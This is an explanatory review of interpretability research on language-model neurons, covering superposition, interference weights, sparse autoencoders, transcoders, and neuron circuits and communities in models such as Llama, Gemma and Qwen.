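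The idea first appeared in a short passage of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper that Cammarata co-wrote before he had observed how neurons develop during training. He has since tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and they too began responding to features similar to those they already responded to.

If superposition explains why a neuron has several meanings, almost any features that rarely interfere could share that neuron, so knowing one meaning would be little help in guessing the others. If the explanation is instead recursive generalisation, a chain of related meanings should connect them, and we should be able to see the chain forming in earlier versions of the model.

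In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them its two poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By comparison, he puts the share of interpretable neurons in OpenAI's 2023 project at about 1.7%, even by that project's most generous measure.

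The new percentages depend on how much of a neuron's behaviour the audit includes. Cammarata notes that weak activations tend to add related meanings. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some apparent exceptions arose because the audit's tool covered only earlier words, so it didn't show that the neuron was predicting "boat" as the next word.

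Whether two subjects are "related" is also partly a matter of judgement, since a determined reader can connect almost any pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its individual coordinates. In a stricter test of recursive generalisation, people would try to pick out a neuron's real combination of meanings from randomly assembled ones.

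### What the critics dispute

The news summary paraphrases three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the basic difficulties remain as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, objects that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Nanda finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall outlook much.

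Hilton's objection could be right even if Cammarata's audit is accurate. A model whose neurons each have a single function can still be too large for anyone to understand. In inneratom-ai's test, the number of neurons needed for each token grew with model size.

Potts's description fits the essay's language-model results better than its image experiments, because Cammarata called the Qwen audit preliminary. His colleagues Tigges et al. published more detailed tests the following month. Cammarata has also acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

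Linsefors (2026) takes a narrower position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. This applies at least to well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. One reason is that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Another is that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into simpler components, which found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

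The residual stream has to compress the neurons' outputs because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. In GPT-2 small, 36,864 neurons across 12 layers all write to the same 768-dimensional stream. Their output vectors therefore can't all be at right angles to each other, even if each neuron has a single clear meaning.

### A connection that only does harm

Superposition should leave traces in the weights, because when two tokens or features have overlapping directions, the model connects them even if the connection is useless. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) reports such a connection in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

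Their example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict the final "E" after the token "IN". The current token affects the prediction partly through the direct route from embedding to unembedding:

virtual weight from "IN" to token k = u(k) · e("IN")

Here e("IN") is the embedding of "IN" and u(k) is the unembedding vector of token k. The largest of these weights promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data. Whenever this weight changes the prediction, the prediction gets worse.

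The model could not simply set the weight to zero. Its vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million pairs of a current and a next token. But the embedding and unembedding together have only about 2.1 million parameters, because each token's vector has only 256 dimensions. Changing one token's vector to fix one pair also changes the weights for that token's other pairs.

This example is especially useful because it involves tokens. Researchers can dispute whether a learned feature or a neuron has one meaning, but "IN" and "utions" are entries in the vocabulary, so the interference can't come from misreading a neuron.

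To find which weights matter, Turner and colleagues measured two quantities. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average variance of the weight's contributions to the logits

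The variance weights each token by its predicted probability. If a connection adds c to the logit of only one token, and that token has probability q, the formula becomes ½ × c² × q × (1 − q). Suppose one connection adds 4 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 20%. The first has an effectiveness of about 0.000008 and the second 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much. "utions" can therefore have the largest weight and still do little damage, because other routes through the model keep its probability low.

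The researchers then extended the analysis to the whole model. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate it, and calculated the connections between tokens, positions, learned features and logits. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the original model's parameter count. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

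In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights were helpful on average, although for some the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Even a stricter count leaves tens of millions of helpful weights in a one-layer model, which is still too many to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that the units they used are the problem, and that the same computation might need far fewer connections in another basis. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic.

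The study is strong evidence that interference occurs in a trained transformer. It does not settle the dispute over MLP neurons, because "IN" and "utions" interfere through the residual stream, where Linsefors also expects superposition.

### Why overlapping features need a sparse dictionary

If a model does store more features than it has dimensions, its activations alone do not determine the values of the features. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ of equal length, 120 degrees apart. These directions add up to zero, so f₁ equals 2f₁ + f₂ + f₃. An activation of f₁ could therefore mean that only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, or that all three are present, with values of 2, 1 and 1. In general, the system h = Wx has more unknowns than equations, so many combinations of feature values fit the same activation.

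If features are sparse, meaning that only a few are usually present at once, the most plausible explanation is the one that uses the fewest directions, which here is f₁ alone. In real models, researchers don't know the directions either, so they must learn a dictionary of them from many activations. The dictionary needs more entries than the activation has dimensions, and each activation should need only a few entries. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to learn such a dictionary for a one-layer transformer.

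## Sparse autoencoders: learned features compared with neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It takes an activation vector from a language model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and rebuilds the original vector from that list. Barez and colleagues trace the method to work on sparse coding in the 1990s. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, which they considered the simplest kind of language model they could not explain.

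### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be the vector of 512 neuron activations at one token. The autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x′ = W_d f + b_d

The encoder produces f, the list of feature activations. It subtracts a constant vector b_d from x, takes the dot product with one row of W_e for each feature, and adds a constant from b_e. When that constant is negative it works as a threshold, because ReLU sets negative results to zero. The decoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of the columns of W_d. Each column is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary.

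Training minimises

loss = average of |x − x′|² + λ × Σ f(i)

The squared distance between x and x′ is the reconstruction error. The sum is an L1 penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. Every column of W_d must have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the activations and double the length of the columns, which would lower the penalty without making f any sparser.

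The penalty resolves the ambiguity of three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions. The penalty is λ for the first feature alone and 4λ for the combination of all three that gives the same vector, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes the autoencoder's activations slightly too small. If λ is 0.1 and a feature's true value is 1, the loss for an activation f is (1 − f)² + 0.1f, which is lowest at f = 0.95.

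Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They concentrated on an autoencoder with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. They left both groups out of their later analyses.

Researchers first tried to train language models that would not need an autoencoder, by forcing very few neurons to be active at once. The neurons still had several meanings. A simple example shows why. A model with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and splits its probability equally among three tokens in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the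 neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The neuron with two meanings gives better predictions, even though superposition is impossible with one active neuron.

### A feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 features responded to text in Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 98% at activations above 5 and 25% at the weakest activations. No neuron responded specifically to Arabic script. The neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of languages other than English.

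The autoencoder had learned only from the MLP activations, so the feature's effect on the output was an independent check. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers gave the model a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest value, the model's continuation changed to match the feature's meaning. A second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, had a feature whose activations correlated with this one at 0.91. Across all the features the researchers analysed, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

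The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically. For ordinary features, one annotator, a co-author of the paper, rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The annotator gave up to 3 points for confidence in an interpretation, 5 for how well the activations fitted it, 3 for how well the effects on the logits fitted it, and 3 for how specific it was. To avoid relying on the texts with the highest activations, the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 intervals that were rated separately. The ratings covered 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

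The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the annotator could not even guess what it represented, while the median feature interval scored 12. This gap is very large, but it rests on one person's judgement and an unusually small model. When a model has 512 neurons to represent all of written language, training strongly favors using each neuron for several purposes.

Bricken and colleagues compared features from a trained transformer with features from one whose weights had been shuffled, and the result depended on the scoring method. They had Claude describe features and predict their activations, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. The shuffled model's features got a higher median score than the trained model's, because many of them responded to a single token and were trivial to describe. Human ratings favoured the trained model, as did a test in which Claude used the descriptions to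 pick out the tokens a feature promotes. Claude was right 74% of the time for the trained model's features, 58% for its neurons, and close to the 50% expected from guessing for the shuffled model's features.

### Features in the residual stream

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked on the same idea in parallel, mainly using the residual streams of two Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Their encoder and decoder shared one matrix, so each feature used the same direction for detection and reconstruction.

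They scored 150 features from each dictionary with OpenAI's explain-and-simulate method. In the early layers, the features scored clearly higher than the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. By layer 4, independent component analysis did about as well, and in the last layer the autoencoder had almost no advantage. Individual scores were modest, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 for the first five features in the layer 1 dictionary.

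For a causal test, Cunningham and colleagues used the task of naming the indirect object. They ran Pythia on "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob". They then moved the stream from one towards the other, one feature at a time:

new x = x + Σ (new activation − old activation) × feature direction

Changing a few features brought the model's output closer to the "Vanessa" output than changing the same number of principal components did. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But sparser dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream less accurately, so the sparser the dictionary, the further the output remained from its target even after every useful feature was changed.

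This comparison uses the coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Those coordinates are a weak baseline, because little in the architecture would cause features to align with them.

### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in the model but not how a layer computed them. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced transcoders in 2024 to describe the computation as well. A transcoder has the same structure, but its input is the vector x that enters an MLP layer, and its target is the vector that the layer adds to the stream:

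f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), y′ = W_d f + b_d

loss = average of |MLP(x) − y′|² + λ × Σ f(i)

Each transcoder feature therefore resembles an ungated neuron, with one direction that activates it and one that it writes. But a transcoder has many more features than the MLP layer has neurons, and only a few are active at a time. Researchers can put the transcoder in place of the MLP layer and follow the connections from the features of one layer to those of the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write directly to several later layers. However, the training objective only rewards matching the MLP layer's output, so a transcoder may compute that output differently from the MLP layer.

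### What learned dictionaries get wrong

Replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction makes a model worse at predicting text. Researchers usually measure the damage as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with ablation − normal loss)

Bricken and colleagues found that the dictionary with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP layer's contribution, and the one with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They warned that removing the MLP layer may be an especially bad baseline, which would make both figures too high.

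The problem is worse in the residual stream because ablation there destroys the whole model. One example from a discussion of this measure on the forum LessWrong had a normal loss of 2, a loss of 3 with the autoencoder and a loss of 13 with ablation. That counts as 91% recovered, but a rise from 2 to 3 cuts the typical probability of the correct token by a factor of 2.7. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who started the discussion, proposed estimating how much compute it would take to train a model of the same quality. By that estimate, a single autoencoder in the stream usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The best result Bushnaq knew of at the time was a tenth, for an OpenAI autoencoder with 16 million features. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from general trends in how models improve with compute.

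Another difficulty is that a dictionary's features depend on its size. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In their dictionary with 4,096 features, it split into three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they saw that it responded to strings that encode readable text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. Splitting can therefore reveal something new, but it can also continue without an obvious end. One larger dictionary had more than a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues suggest that smaller dictionaries give a useful summary of the finer features, but there may be no correct number of features.

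A related fault, called absorption, leaves gaps in general features. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "lion" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and its activation at the word "lion" is their sum. A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both at a strength of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "lion" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the sum alone at a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favours the lower penalty, so the "animal" feature ends up responding to other animals but not to lions.

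Learned features have also done poorly against simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders did not beat ordinary logistic regression across 113 classification tasks. This weakens the case for using learned features as detectors when labelled examples are available, but it matters less for finding properties that nobody has labelled, such as the encoded text in base64 strings.

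### Neurons before the output projection

These faults would be acceptable if neurons were a much worse unit. Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had measured neurons in the wrong place. They looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that determine whether a verb is singular or plural, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb must agree with "secretaries". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 to test it.

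An MLP layer first computes its neuron activations, h, and then multiplies them by an output matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream:

m = W_down h

Earlier studies had often used the coordinates of m as the "neurons" to compare with autoencoder features. But m is a vector in the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, whereas the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of h separately. Suppose a neuron that detects plurals has the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its contribution is a single number in h but is spread over all four coordinates of m, each of which also contains contributions from other neurons. A circuit made of coordinates of m would need all four to capture this one neuron, and would include the other neurons' contributions too. In Llama, using h instead of m made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

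The remaining gap came partly from the method for choosing neurons. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, the method by which Dai and colleagues had found knowledge neurons. They approximated it in ten steps, and the result can be noisy in deep models. They switched to RelP, which treats the model as linear around a single input. It holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, along with the curved part of the Swish function, and then calculates

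score = (activation on the original − activation on the altered sentence) × gradient of the logit difference

RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two values. For example, a gated neuron might multiply 2 by 3 to get 6. The gradient for each factor is the other factor, so multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each a credit of 6, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients reduces each credit to 3, so the total matches the actual activation of 6. The calculation takes one backward pass instead of ten.

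Arora and colleagues used mean ablation to test the resulting circuits on the unmodified model. A circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. (A neuron used at two token positions counts twice, and the "about 100" in the paper's abstract is an order of magnitude.) Circuits of autoencoder features needed a similar number of parts, even though the researchers let them include the reconstruction error alongside the features. Neurons have no such error because they are the model's own components.

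Choosing between two verb forms is a narrow task, so the researchers also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Earlier researchers had found a similar chain of steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which makes the neuron result more convincing, but it still depended on selecting 23 of the 257 neurons by hand. Connections are even harder to interpret, because a verb-agreement circuit that was over 80% faithful needed about 100,000 of them.

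### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons can serve the same purpose as transcoder features, those features may themselves be neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). They first split each gated neuron into two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron.

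Such features were a minority of every dictionary, but they were active more than ten times as often as the others and so accounted for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, they made up 3.6% of the dictionary for the 1-billion-parameter model and 17.7% for the 27-billion-parameter one. When Nanda earlier replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, only 4% of the autoencoder's features were well explained by a single neuron. That result seems to conflict with the late-layer figure, partly because Nanda counted dictionary entries rather than activations. His 4% is close to the 3.6% for the smallest Gemma model, which is also a share of dictionary entries.

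Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested how well neurons can replace a whole MLP layer. They kept only the 50 or so strongest activations at each token and set the rest to zero. This worked badly on its own, but after they trained one matrix to correct the layer's output, the model's predictions stayed closer to the originals than they did with a transcoder. The transcoder was still much better at reconstructing the layer's output vector, so part of what it learns improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions much.

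A further test compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. Their agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The test covers only small changes, and the low overall agreement suggests that even the neuron features imitate the MLP layer imperfectly.

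The most direct evidence about which features are real comes from training a transcoder twice and comparing the results. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points disagree on most of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features in one run that closely matched a feature in the other.

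| Features in the transcoder | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A transcoder about 30 times as wide had only slightly more than twice as many stable features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that larger transcoders are unlikely to solve the problem. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because the number of stable features that do not copy a neuron rose from about 2,200 to 11,500 in their results, and some of those features may be real properties of the model that no single neuron represents.

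Incomplete training may partly explain the unstable features. In one type of transcoder, many features that did not copy a neuron had barely moved from their random starting directions, but in another type, most active features had moved a long way. The features a transcoder learns also depend considerably on where training starts. When the researchers started the features at neuron directions, 92% were aligned with a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start.

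### Where learned features do better

Single neurons were poor detectors of specific two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 such phrases from web text and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each. The text that activated the feature most strongly contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's top text almost never did.

However, the same neurons scored 0.988 out of 1 on a standard measure of detection. A neuron can be reliably more active on a phrase than on most other text and still respond more strongly to something else. Gurnee and colleagues had seen the same pattern in Pythia's neurons for "social security". Mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons, which may help. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the text that most activated the neuron contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

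Learned features also have the advantage in early layers and on weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found almost no neuron features in the early layers of some models. They suspect that early neurons have more meanings, which makes them less useful for a transcoder to copy. On their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they became noticeably harder when the test included the whole range of activations. The circuits built from neurons mostly leave out weak activations.

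A feature can also clarify what several neurons do together. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that each had several meanings were active in layer 22, and none was specific to red. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate some meanings that neurons really mix. They are less sure that the model uses the separated features.

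The choice between learned features and neurons may depend on the particular dictionary. When researchers traced predictions through whole models, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the prediction than the same number of neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

### Neuron communities

Arora and colleagues started from tasks that people had chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched for groups of neurons without naming a task. This removes one of the main attractions of autoencoders, which is that they can find things nobody was looking for. The team, mostly at Goodfire, used Llama 3.1 8B and worked in four steps:

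1. For each of 10 million prompts, estimate how much each neuron influences the predicted next token, and keep the top five neurons in each layer.
2. Link two neurons if they appear together much more often than their individual frequencies would suggest.
3. Divide the resulting network into communities, using a standard algorithm at six levels of detail.
4. Test each community on new prompts. Removing it must change the prediction substantially. Keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers must leave the prediction nearly intact. Removing those layers' neurons altogether must do damage, since otherwise there would be nothing to explain.

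In the last step, the researchers always kept a few neurons that were influential on more than a fifth of all prompts.

One community of six neurons in six layers made words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing all six changed the predictions after "an" drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four of the always-influential neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of only 0.053. On prompts where the community passed the tests, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so ablating neurons one at a time would not have revealed their effect.

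Other communities dealt with plurals, closing brackets, fixed phrases such as "each other", and arithmetic. Removing 42 neurons in four layers changed the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from 47 to 43. A community of seven neurons copied names from earlier in the text, and a single neuron in it was critical. Communities therefore differ in how much their members can replace one another.

Communities of at most 128 neurons passed all the tests on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. A community could pass by accounting for the contribution of only one layer rather than the whole prediction. The share fell to 8.7% when the researchers required at least four layers and to 3.3% when they required twelve.

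The tests used zero ablation, which can exaggerate the damage from removing a community but also makes it harder for a community to pass when the researchers remove everything else. The tests covered only the last token of each prompt, so they missed any calculation shared by neurons at several positions. Each neuron could belong to only one community at each level of detail. Nearly 90% of prompts remain unexplained, and Shilov and colleagues cannot tell how many of these involve small groups of neurons that their method missed. They did not run learned features through the same tests, so it is unknown whether a dictionary would explain more prompts.
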